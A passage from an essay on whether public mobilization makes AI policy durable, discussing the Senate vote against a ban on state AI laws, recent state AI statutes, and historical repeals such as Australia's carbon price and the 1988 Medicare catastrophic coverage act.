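The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the ban on state AI laws is the clearest case of public influence. The ban had passed the House inside a huge budget bill, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the ban was in it. Leicht credits the ban's defeat to popular opposition channeled by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, and says PauseAI's contribution was tiny by comparison. The margin exaggerates how much senators disliked the ban, because even Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it had clearly lost.

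Despite that defeat, Republican leaders tried again later in 2025, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The opponents had stopped one proposal but hadn't created a law or institution that would prevent the next.

Insiders had more influence on the state laws. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2024, even though polls showed public support for it, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report shaped the milder law he signed a year later. New York's governor then brought her state's law closer to California's before signing it. Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditing firms could become some of the defenders the law needs, since they would lose business if the state repealed it.

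### Policies the public fought over

Public mobilization doesn't guarantee that a policy will last. In 2011, after years of debate in Australia over pricing carbon emissions, tens of thousands of people rallied for a carbon price, while opponents held their own rallies. Prime Minister Julia Gillard had said before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax under her government, so many voters felt betrayed when she introduced a carbon price. It took effect in July 2012, but Tony Abbott won the 2013 election promising to abolish it, and parliament repealed it in July 2014.

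Gillard had tried to create beneficiaries by giving households tax cuts and higher pensions to cover their bigger energy bills. But Abbott promised to let them keep this money, so they had no financial reason to defend the carbon price. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public lender from the same package, survived because the Senate refused to abolish it, and by then it had loans and clients.

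The public can also turn against a policy that insiders thought was politically secure. In 1988 Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act by large majorities, with the support of the biggest organization of older Americans. The act gave older Americans better health coverage and charged the richest of them up to $800 a year extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum, and even poorer retirees, who stood to gain the most, turned against it. Congress repealed it about a year later, as Patashnik and Zelizer recount. Advocates of AI rules could make the same mistake if they assumed that the public agreed with experts and campaign groups.

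### Why the cases can't settle the question

The Australian repeal shows that a public fight doesn't guarantee that a policy will last, while airline deregulation and the acid rain market show that policies can last without a mass movement. But these examples can't establish whether public support usually makes AI policy more durable.

Comparing the Biden order with the state laws mainly means comparing an executive order with statutes, which are harder to repeal. The Senate vote shows that an angry public can stop a proposal, but stopping a new law is usually easier than passing and keeping one. Mobilization may also be most common where a policy already has powerful opponents, so policies with a movement behind them could fail more often than those without one, even if the movement helped every policy it supported.

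The state laws are also too new to show how long they will last. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research that found a 1% yearly chance of termination for US spending programs in their first ten years. A much less durable law, with a 20% yearly chance of repeal, would still have an 80% chance of surviving its first year, compared with 99% for a typical program. California's law has been in force for 11 months, so its survival so far is very weak evidence of its durability.
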